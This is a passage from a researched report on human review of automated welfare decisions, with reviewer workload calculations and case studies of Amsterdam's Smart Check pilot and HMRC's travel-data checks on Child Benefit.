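|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that decides, or that calculates a decisive score | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the person can complain or sue |
| British rules | The organisation responsible for the decision | The decision counts as solely automated, and the person can obtain human intervention |
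| Canada's directive | The federal department | The government can take measures against the department, and the person has the ordinary routes of appeal |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The federal agency | The agency must stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver |
| EU AI Act | The provider and the authority | Regulators can intervene once the duties apply, and each country decides how far they can fine public bodies |

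The Canadian and US rules depend on a government enforcing its own instructions. Data protection law gives the claimant more recourse, but she has to find out that software made the decision and then complain.

### A workload test

None of these rules specifies how many reviewers an authority should hire, but a short calculation can show when careful review is impossible, however well trained and empowered the reviewers are.

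Five reviewers who each work seven hours a day have 2,100 minutes a day between them. If a case takes 20 minutes, which is enough to read the claim, check a document or two and write down a reason, the team can decide 105 cases a day. The hypothetical system described earlier flagged 7,250 claims, which would take the team 69 working days, or about 14 weeks.

| Arrangement | Minutes per case | Working days needed |
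|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers | 20 | 69 |
| Five reviewers, two separate reviews of each case | 20 for each review | 138 |
| Five reviewers with a ten-day deadline | 2.9 | 10 |
| 35 reviewers with a ten-day deadline | 20 | 10 |

With five reviewers and a ten-day deadline, each case gets less than three minutes. A reviewer might spot a misspelled name or an impossible date in that time, but she could not phone the claimant or wait for a payslip. An authority that sets these conditions has decided that its reviewers will accept most of the software's output, even if its policy encourages them to disagree.

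Seven hours of review a day is also a high estimate, because it leaves no time for training or meetings. If these take an hour a day, the 69 days become 81. Cases also vary around the 20-minute average. If four in five take ten minutes and the fifth takes an hour, the average is still 20 minutes, but a reviewer with a quota of 21 cases a day will be tempted to rush the long ones, where mistakes are probably most common.

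If the reviewers work steadily through the 7,250 flags, the average wait is about seven weeks. With a benefit of £100 a week, the state would withhold about £3.3 million from entitled people if it stopped payments as soon as cases were flagged. If it kept paying, about £1.7 million would go to people who were not entitled to it. Thirty-five reviewers would cut the average wait to a week. The work would still take about 345 person-days, so the main difficulty would be finding 30 more people who know the job, rather than paying them.

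The problem is much smaller if the flags do not all arrive at once. Spread over a year of 220 working days, 7,250 flags come to 33 a day, which two reviewers could handle. An authority can spread flags out by releasing them only as fast as its staff can decide them. Australia did the opposite in 2016, when it sent more than 20,000 Robodebt notices a week. Checking each notice first, at 20 minutes apiece, would have required about 190 full-time reviewers.

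### Measuring whether review is real

An authority may have enough reviewers and still not know whether they are paying attention. The EDPS recommends tracking how often reviewers override the system and how many errors they detect, and reporting the results to management.

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is right. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that scores the risk of domestic violence from a questionnaire, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If 95% of the recommendations were right, officers who judged every case correctly would have followed them just as often. If only 80% were right, the officers accepted at least 15 wrong recommendations per 100 cases.

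High rates can mislead too, as with the bail judges in Kentucky. A reviewer who cleared two out of three of the 7,250 flags at random would have a high rate but, unlike a perfect reviewer, would clear some correct flags and uphold some wrong ones.

| | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who clears two in three at random |
|---|---|---|
| Flags overridden | 4,850 | about 4,830 |
| Entitled people wrongly confirmed as suspect | 0 | about 1,620 |
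| Incorrect claims wrongly cleared | 0 | 1,600 |

Their override rates are almost identical. Changes in the rate are more informative. If overrides halve in the month after managers introduce a new target, or one reviewer overrides a tenth as often as colleagues with similar cases, someone should look at the files.

Planted errors test attention more directly. Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images, and screeners get immediate feedback on whether they caught them. The EDPS checklist recommends similar tests for reviewers, as long as they harm nobody and do not make the reviewers' work worse. A benefits office could add invented claims with a missing document or someone else's income, and record how many the reviewers catch. A hundred such cases would take five reviewers about one working day.

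Small tests measure a team's ability to catch errors more precisely than one person's. If the team catches 80 of 100 planted errors, its true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. If one reviewer catches 16 of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from 58% to 92%, a range too wide to justify disciplining or praising her. The tests also cover only errors that someone thought of planting. In Michigan, such a test might have rewarded examiners for applying the faulty rules.

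Review times are most useful for showing that a review did not happen, as with the Michigan fraud cases that closed within seconds. Long times are much weaker evidence that one did, since a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else. Averages are weaker still, because nine files at one minute each and one left open for 191 minutes average the 20 minutes the authority planned for. The authority should therefore look at how the times are distributed.

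The most convincing check is probably to decide a sample of cases again. A second reviewer works from the original documents, with more time than usual and without seeing the score or the first decision. At 40 minutes a case, 100 cases would take the team of five about two days. Disagreements give the authority specific files to investigate, although they do not show who was right. If both reviewers depend on the same faulty record, they may reach the same wrong answer, so some checks should include contacting the claimant.

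### Does every claimant need a human decision?

Some scholars think individual review is the wrong safeguard for large programmes. In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), the law professor Jerry Mashaw doubted that hearings and appeals could secure accurate welfare decisions and wanted agencies to use systematic quality control. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq rejects a general right to have a person decide and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Human officials are also biased and inconsistent, and their reasoning can be harder to audit than a program's.

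The numbers give this view some support. The EDPS checklist mentions checking 10% of decision logs as an example. A random tenth of the flags is 725 files, which the five reviewers could check in about seven days. That would show that roughly two thirds of the flags were wrong, to within three or four percentage points. Reviewing every flag takes ten times as long, and reviewers who concentrate on single files may never add up their results.

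However, about 4,365 of the 4,850 entitled people would not be in the sample, and an accurate estimate of the error rate would not help those whose payments had already stopped. The EDPS points out that sampling normally happens after decisions have taken effect and gives no redress to people outside the sample.

Others defend human decisions for reasons that do not depend on accuracy. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that whoever judges another person should be open to being judged in the same way. An official may need benefits one day, which a program never will. This is a good reason to want a person to decide, but a much weaker one when the official has under three minutes and can do little more than sign.

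There is also a practical reason, which seems stronger. The claimant often has the one piece of information that would change the result, such as a payslip or a new address. Quality control cannot find it if it isn't in the database, so someone has to ask her.

Offering a human only on request takes less staff time, but few people may ask. Michigan's claimants appealed only about 7% of fraud findings. If the same share of the 4,850 entitled people asked for a person, five reviewers could handle their cases in just over three days, but more than 4,500 others would get no human decision.

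When a decision would take away money that someone lives on, a person should make it before the payment stops. Software can approve many claims alone, as long as staff check samples of both approvals and refusals. If an authority has five reviewers who each work seven hours a day, and each case takes 20 minutes, it should send them no more than 105 proposed stops a day and keep paying anyone whose case is still waiting for review.

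## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a pilot that was stopped

In 2023 Amsterdam piloted software that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city had prepared for many of the problems that made review ineffective in Michigan and in the Dutch childcare-benefits affair. An official checked every flag, and could see the main reasons for the flag, before an investigation began. The city had also tested the model for bias on past applications. The pilot still led to more investigations and a new pattern of wrong flags, and the city abandoned the model that November.

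The case is unusually well documented. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, asked for the code and documents in January 2023 and got them at once. Privacy law kept the city from sharing data on individual applicants, so the journalists designed tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results, which are reliable only if city staff ran the tests honestly and carefully. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

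### How the model chose applications

Before the pilot, caseworkers read each welfare application and sent doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. An investigation can delay money the applicant needs. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by journalists from Lighthouse Reports and two other outlets, cites city figures showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the initial screening from caseworkers. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the applications it investigated and save €2.4 million a year.

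Smart Check was AI in the narrow sense, used for decision support. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict which applications were worth investigating. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that can stand in for ethnic origin, such as postcodes.

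The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature, and sometimes for pairs of features, and adds up the results. Staff can see how much each feature raised or lowered the score, which many other machine-learned models do not show. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

### From a flag to a decision

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a government database called the Algorithm Register, describes what staff did after the system flagged an application. An enforcement employee checked whether the application deserved an investigation. If it did, a second enforcement employee investigated and gave advice, and an employee of the income department then made the decision. Applications that weren't flagged went straight to the income department, whose staff could still refer them for investigation.

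*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (legal protection against risk profiling; Çapkurt, 2025) describes a six-question checklist for the official who took the first step. One question was whether the three data points that mattered most to the model clearly suggested that something was wrong. Others concerned the applicant's income, assets and residence status. Amsterdam's officials therefore had specific things to check, unlike the officials in the childcare affair.

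Çapkurt is vice-chair of Amsterdam's personal data commission, one of the bodies that had approved the project. She thinks that because staff had this discretion, the selection was probably not a solely automated decision under the GDPR, unlike SCHUFA's credit scores. She is less sure that the city told flagged applicants why the model had picked them.

### The shadow run

The city first had the model score applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

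The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which authorities rarely do. They were also biased, but in the opposite direction, wrongly selecting women and Dutch nationals more often. The model had learned from the work of city staff, but it had not simply copied the bias the city measured in its caseworkers.

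### Two measures of fairness

To test the model for bias, the city chose to compare the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. If 100 women apply and the model wrongly flags 12 of them, it treats the sexes equally by this measure if it also wrongly flags 12% of the men who apply. The city reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden that groups should bear equally.

An alternative measure is the share of flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly. If this share differs between groups, a flag is stronger evidence against some people than against others. The city thought this measure focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. The two measures led to opposite conclusions about the original model.

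| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (the rival measure) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but against Dutch applicants by the rival measure, because flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often.

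The city measured the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, which equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of those flags that were wrong. For non-Dutch applicants, 53.0% times 33.3% gives 17.7%. If the model flags one group more often, the two groups can have the same share of wrongly flagged people only if the flags in the first group are right more often, so the groups can't be equal on both the share of people wrongly flagged and the share of flags that were wrong.

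Other figures that Lighthouse Reports published imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data had applications worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. A model that was equally good at finding such applications in both groups would therefore flag non-Dutch applicants more often.

The city could have satisfied both measures only by flagging the same share of each group with the same accuracy. If the model flagged 40% of each group and a third of the flags in each were wrong, it would miss 43% of the Dutch applications worth investigating and 55% of the non-Dutch ones. It would also flag about 33% of the non-Dutch applications not worth investigating, compared with 25% of the Dutch ones. These differences may be acceptable, but accepting them is a political choice that the city cannot make by calculation.

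The difference in true rates is uncertain because it depends on which past cases city staff had labelled as worth investigating, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the reverse. If people with non-Western nationalities tended to have more addresses on file, for example, the number of addresses would become a weaker predictor of whether a case was worth investigating.

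This worked on the city's measure, and the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Predictably, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the rival measure grew substantially. The gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct, did too. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women.

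Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city moved on to live use. A second shadow run before that, on applications from the following year, would have been useful, because a correction designed to remove a bias in one set of data may not work on the next. The city discovered this when it used the model on real applicants.

### The live pilot

Sources give different dates for the pilot. The Algorithm Register gives April to July 2023, Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, and Çapkurt, who draws on the city's final evaluation, gives April to August. The register entry describes the pilot as ongoing, so its dates may be the planned ones.

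The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, about one in four. This led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. According to Lighthouse Reports, a flagged application was barely more likely to deserve investigation than one picked by a caseworker. The bias had also changed direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. The journalists also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city had not checked for.

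Smart Check probably flagged too many applications because more than half of the cases in its training data were worth investigating, while caseworkers had picked out only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Suppose an application scores 0.56 and the score is a probability. If half of all cases are worth investigating, the odds for this application are 56 to 44. If only 7% are, the starting odds are 7 to 93 instead of 50 to 50, or about 13 times lower. The odds for this application fall by the same factor, so the probability that it is worth investigating is about 9%.

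The true share may be higher than 7%, since caseworkers miss things, but a threshold of 0.56 was probably far too low, and the city could easily have raised it. A shadow run on ordinary applications should reveal this problem, because staff need only count the flags. It is unclear why Amsterdam's shadow run did not. A higher threshold would not have explained the new bias and might not have removed it.

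### How good a test was it?

The pilot's main weakness was the lack of a comparison with the caseworkers' own selection. Lighthouse Reports says that the model completely replaced that selection, so nobody knows whom the caseworkers would have picked from the same applications. The Pulitzer Center's article from the same investigation says that a person was to review each application in parallel. The city's flow chart, which Çapkurt reproduces, fits the Lighthouse Reports account better. It shows staff using the checklist only after the model had flagged an application, and an official who already knows about the flag cannot provide an independent comparison.

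This makes it hard to settle a disagreement about the results. In a January 2024 letter, the city maintained that the model had been more effective than the manual process at selecting applications worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports found almost no improvement. Both could be right if they counted different things, because a model that flags more people with the same accuracy finds more problems in total. But the caseworkers' figures must come from another period, when different people were applying. The city could have avoided this problem by leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers, much as the Colorado trial withheld the score for about half of households.

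The pilot was also too small to measure bias precisely. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a gap of 22% would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. With numbers this small, women could plausibly have been anywhere from 6% less likely to 58% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If more of the flags were wrong, the estimate would be more precise, but still rough.

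The city would have needed about 5,400 applications to detect a gap of this size reliably, under the same assumptions. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, wanted roughly another 12 months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in between 3,800 and 6,300 more applications, depending on which reported dates are right. His request was therefore statistically reasonable, but it would have meant investigating many more people with a model that might be discriminating against them.

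The city said it stopped the pilot because it could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can, and that the real questions are how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise it. With a stop rule, a threshold fixed in advance at which an authority pauses a system, the city would have had to decide how much bias was acceptable before it saw the results. For example, it could have decided to stop if any large group was more than 20% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and then worked out how many applications it needed to measure that.

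### The Participation Council's objection

The Participation Council, which advises the city on behalf of the people the model was meant to check, opposed the experiment. Its 15 members include benefit recipients and advocates. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In response to its criticism, the city used fewer variables and dropped age, but the council still objected after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that "such an experiment affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It also called the algorithm disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

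De Koning replied that the council would never have supported the project as a whole. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system and that its members feared another scandal. His reply doesn't answer the objection, though it may describe the mood correctly, and the fear was reasonable after the childcare affair.

A better answer, in the city's register entry, is that staff already investigated people who were entitled to welfare, and the city expected a more accurate and even-handed model to spare some of them. Keeping the caseworkers' process also affected people's rights, especially if that process was biased. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, agreed that it was biased and said the council had always said so.

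However, this answer assumes that the model is better than the caseworkers, which the pilot was supposed to test. The objection applies much less to the shadow run, which used people's data but did not expose them to investigation. In the pilot, applicants carried that risk. They were told about Smart Check on the application form and could opt out, but none did. This is weak evidence that they agreed, because people who have applied for money to live on are unlikely to risk annoying those who decide whether they get it.

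The council's 3% figure is less conclusive than it sounds, because the model was meant to flag errors as well as fraud, and errors are more common. Most flags can still be wrong when few applications are faulty, as in the worked example near the beginning.

The elected city council had little influence on the decision either. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start, and nobody asked them for the kind of approval that Green's proposal would have required. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, the city credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on Smart Check and records that the algorithm was discontinued, but does not mention that the Participation Council had asked for it to be discontinued.

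### The cost, and the return to caseworkers

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024, but the model was out of use well before then.

The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte. The estimate is rough because existing teams did much of the work. It comes to about €340 for each application the model scored, although most of the money went on development. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the city could instead have hired more people for personal contact with residents.

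Stopping the pilot was easy because the caseworkers were still there and could resume the selection. But stopping also restored a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, thought ending the pilot let the city avoid this problem, and pointed out that returning to the caseworkers' process was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its staff, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

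## Child Benefit checks in the UK: a pilot changed before rollout

Amsterdam stopped after its pilot gave disappointing results. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, successfully piloted checks on Child Benefit, but then changed the process and used the new version on more than six times as many families. In autumn 2025 it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, about 14,400 of whom turned out to be entitled to the money.

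HMRC matched data and then had staff make enquiries, without using AI in the narrow sense. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending for Parliament.

### What the travel records miss

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families, who normally have to live in the UK. HMRC checks residence when a parent first claims, but may then have no contact with the family until the child turns 16. If the family emigrates without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years.

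HMRC therefore turned to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which holds data on international travel. HMRC sends it the claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office returns a match for anyone who appears to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

Most of the records are passenger details that airlines and other carriers submit before a journey. The UK does not collect border-control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold the data on people arriving. A match therefore means that someone was due to leave and that the Home Office found no record of a return journey.

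If a mother in Belfast flies to Spain for a week, returns through Dublin and takes a bus home, the records show her leaving the UK but not returning, so after 12 weeks she appears to have emigrated. The same could happen to a father who flew to France and came home by ferry, because HMRC at first used only flight data. Someone who cancelled a trip because a child fell ill could also appear to have left. The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could not establish where a person lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

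### The 2024 pilot

The Digital Economy Act 2017, which allowed the two departments to share this data, required them to start with a pilot. The pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, which avoided the risk of testing the method on unusually suspicious claims.

The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC staff removed 79 for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died or working abroad for the government. Experienced staff then searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show the wages employers pay and the tax they deduct. If a claimant had continued to work in the UK during or after the apparent absence, staff dropped the case and the payments continued. This check removed 527 cases, or 12% of all matches. It took some judgement, because people living abroad can still receive a pension or a company director's salary. It also could not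 clear self-employed people, whom PAYE does not cover.

HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 claimants, suspended their payments immediately and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It decided that 2,245 of them (61%) were ineligible. The National Audit Office also gives a figure of 54% for the pilot, which is the same 2,245 people as a share of all 4,183 matches, including the 527 whom the payroll check had cleared. The 54% measures how accurate the matches were before the payroll check, so it is the figure to compare with the rollout, in which HMRC suspended people without that check.

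HMRC estimated that the pilot prevented about £15 million in wrong payments. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports that just 15 investigators ran it. HMRC forecast gross savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, well above the £3 minimum the government usually expects. With that return, HMRC could have afforded a slower and more expensive process.

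The pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 families who were entitled to them. HMRC still took the 61% as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments first and ask afterwards, and it expected eligible claimants to face only a "small additional administrational burden".

### What changed in August 2025

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, from August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | before the enquiry | at the end of the enquiry |
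| Staff | experienced compliance staff | temporary staff |
| Form for people who had travelled to Europe | 14 questions | 14 pages, more than 70 questions |
| Period the Home Office searched | previous 12 months | previous five years |
| Payments | suspended when the enquiry opened | suspended when the enquiry opened |

HMRC made the first two changes because the staff it had planned to use were not available in time. It had chosen staff from tax credits, a benefit that closed in April 2025, because they had experience of compliance work. It brought in temporary staff instead, decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them to do at the start, and moved the check to the end.

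The simple checks that remained at the start would not show that an ordinary claimant still lived in Leeds. HMRC told the auditors that it made no automated decisions, because an employee suspended each payment by hand and could consider other circumstances. The system was therefore decision support with a human in the loop. But the employee had little information about where the family lived beyond the travel match she was supposed to check.

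Some people who move to Europe can keep Child Benefit under the agreement on Britain's departure from the European Union. The pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them, so it used the longer form. However, it did not test the form before sending it to everyone in the exercise who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), whatever their nationality. HMRC believes this group included most of the claimants. Recipients had to find travel tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records from their doctor.

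Nobody decided to lengthen the search period, and HMRC discovered only after the rollout had begun that the Home Office data now went back five years. It had not noticed earlier because the share of claimants with a match was about the same as in the pilot. A period five times as long should normally produce more matches, so the unchanged rate was a reason to look more closely. The extra years brought in old journeys with no recorded return, and even claims for children born after the supposed absence.

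### Who decided, and why nobody had to approve it

At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff from operations, analysis and policy decided to move the payroll check and lengthen the form. HMRC says they felt empowered to make such decisions. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and no committee had the job of approving the move from pilot to rollout. HMRC's internal auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks.

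In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2026) said the change was meant to streamline the process, and that employment would be checked during any later enquiry. To the department, this looks like a change in the order of two steps, but it determined whether payments stopped for a family with a parent in work.

A cross-government board led by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury oversees data sharing under the Digital Economy Act. It considers whether departments share data lawfully, securely and no more than necessary. Each department is responsible for what it does with the matches afterwards. HMRC had to report any changes it made during the pilot, but neither the board's approval nor the agreement with the Home Office required it to report later changes.

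In June, a month after the workshop had changed the process, HMRC asked the board to approve a wider rollout based on the pilot. It did not mention the changes when it received final approval in July. Although the law required a pilot, nothing required HMRC to use the tested process in the rollout.

The board told the auditors that it expects to hear about major changes, and it now requires departments to declare them once a year. A yearly declaration might not have helped here, because HMRC opened all the enquiries in the first rollout within three months.

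### What the rollout found

The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as they stood in April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot, the people in the second row never knew that HMRC had checked them, but in the rollout HMRC stopped their payments before clearing them. The National Audit Office said in its summary that HMRC had suspended more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. That figure excludes the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared, and including them brings the total to 14,156.

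Moving the payroll check explains only part of the fall from 54% to 38%. Without the people that check cleared, the share found ineligible still fell from 61% in the pilot to about 51% of settled cases in the rollout. The five-year search probably contributed. HMRC attributes the fall to a later change that let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents. This could have let some ineligible people through. It could also have helped eligible people who would have failed the pilot's stricter test because they could not find the paperwork, in which case the pilot's 54% was too high.

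The pilot's process would have done considerable harm even if HMRC had not changed it. In the pilot, 34% of matches led HMRC to suspend payments to an entitled family. At that rate, 23,794 matches would have affected about 8,000 such families. Dropping the early payroll check and making the other changes added roughly 6,000 more, but most of the harm came from suspending payments before hearing from families, which HMRC had tested and regarded as a success.

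The matches were least reliable in Northern Ireland. John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave the final figures in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that September. Of the 826 claimants there who faced an enquiry, 744 (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% in the rest of the UK. The gaps in the data on journeys through Ireland were already documented. If Northern Ireland had the same share of enquiries in the pilot, it would have had only about 130, too few to affect the overall result, so someone would have had to look at them separately to notice the problem. The problem came from the route people took, as HMRC later found that once it left out travellers to Ireland, claimants in Northern Ireland were ineligible about as often as those elsewhere.

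### Why the early figures misled

For several months, the checks looked far less accurate than they turned out to be. The Marks letter gives monthly outcomes in rounded figures.

| | Found eligible | Found ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
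| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

Eligible people's cases closed first, so the cases closed by November were mostly the ones that were easy to clear. HMRC could clear someone with a British payslip in seconds, and a parent who had lost money had good reason to phone. Someone who had moved to Australia might never reply, and HMRC could not end the claim until the deadline, which it had extended, had passed.

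Early figures affected the public debate. In January 2026, GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* reported that Marks had told MPs HMRC had so far confirmed about 1,109 cases as non-compliant, around 5% of those targeted. The same month, Dunton's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (2026) reported that almost three quarters of the people affected had their payments back. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises a letter from March 2026, says that HMRC corrected its figures after further quality checks. The final number of eligible claimants is about 14,400, lower than the 17,000 in Dunton's headline.

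The 8% figure could still have changed a lot as HMRC closed its remaining cases. In November, it had found 1,000 people ineligible and had 12,000 cases left. The final share found ineligible could have been anywhere from 4%, if everyone in those cases was eligible, to 55%, if no one was. But the rollout had clearly gone badly wrong for many families. HMRC had already confirmed that 10,800 people were eligible, so at least 45% of the people whose payments it had suspended were entitled to their money.

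HMRC's findings of ineligibility were not always final either. The number of these findings fell by about 300 between March and July, as people asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence.

### How HMRC noticed and what it repaired

HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week until the middle of September. This slow start could have worked as a second pilot, because by 14 September HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries and nearly half of those claimants had reached their one-month deadline to reply. But HMRC was tracking ineligible claims and losses prevented, and had no direct measure of how claimants fared. It then increased the pace to more than 5,000 enquiries a week.

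The first clear sign of a problem was a rise in the number of calls HMRC handled about the checks, from 132 in the week beginning 15 September to 2,798 in the week beginning 20 October. Much of the increase came from the larger number of enquiries, but calls also rose from 4% of active enquiries to 13%. The complaint figures did not rise, because they covered Child Benefit as a whole, and a problem affecting 24,000 families is hard to see among nearly seven million.

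Members of Parliament were also passing on their constituents' cases. Articles in the Guardian and the Northern Irish investigative news site The Detail showed that HMRC was relying on airline bookings that people had never used, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach cavalier, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026).

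HMRC recognised around mid-October that it had to act. It had taken about two and a half months to detect the problem, far less than in Michigan or under Robodebt. But HMRC opened more enquiries in the week beginning 20 October than in any other, and didn't stop opening them until the end of the month. Nearly a quarter of all the suspensions, about 5,600, came in the last two weeks of October.

HMRC made most of the repairs within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. It trained the new staff to do a simplified payroll check and, as a result, automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also apologised, set up a dedicated telephone team, accepted confirmation by phone and allowed four more weeks for replies. If temporary staff could learn a simpler check in a few weeks, HMRC could probably have given them one before the rollout.

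HMRC backdated the payments of everyone it found eligible. It had settled 76% of these cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so about 1,000 entitled families were still waiting at New Year. It could not tell the auditors how long suspensions lasted on average. At 2026–27 rates, Child Benefit for two children is £44.95 a week, so an eight-week suspension would withhold about £360.

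By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low total and the low number of complaints. However, people had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything, and a parent who has just spent weeks collecting bank statements and school letters may well decide not to gather more evidence for £63.

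### HMRC's case for the checks

HMRC mainly argues that the checks find real overpayments. By July 2026 it had found about 9,300 ineligible claimants in the first rollout, and it puts the gross savings at £60 million. Its earlier methods missed people who left the UK without telling any part of the department. HMRC also argued against asking every family to confirm its eligibility from time to time, because this would burden millions of people to find the small minority who are ineligible.

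These are good reasons to use travel data, but the £60 million savings figure needs careful interpretation. It works out at about £6,450 for each of the 9,300 ineligible claimants, or several years of Child Benefit, so it probably includes future payments that HMRC expects to avoid. It is also a gross figure, and HMRC has not yet worked out what the repairs cost. Not all of the 9,300 claimants were committing fraud. Most Child Benefit overpayments happen because someone has not reported a change in circumstances.

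HMRC also ends a claim when nobody replies, so some of the 9,300 may be people who never answered. A missing reply is better evidence here than an unanswered questionnaire was in Michigan, because a family that has emigrated is unlikely to answer letters sent to its old address, and a family that still lives there will usually notice that the payments have stopped. But some eligible people may have given up on a form with more than 70 questions.

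The auditors wanted HMRC to keep using such methods under better control. Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, took a similar view in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026), praising the pilot as innovative but calling the first rollout "poorly managed".

### The restart in 2026

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with a safer default. A claimant now has a month to send evidence while payments continue. If she does not reply, HMRC suspends the payments and gives her another month before deciding whether to end the claim.

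Staff again check payroll records before they contact anyone. The travel data now include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland and children born after the apparent absence. The first form has 15 questions, and claimants need two kinds of evidence instead of four. Since April they have been able to send it online.

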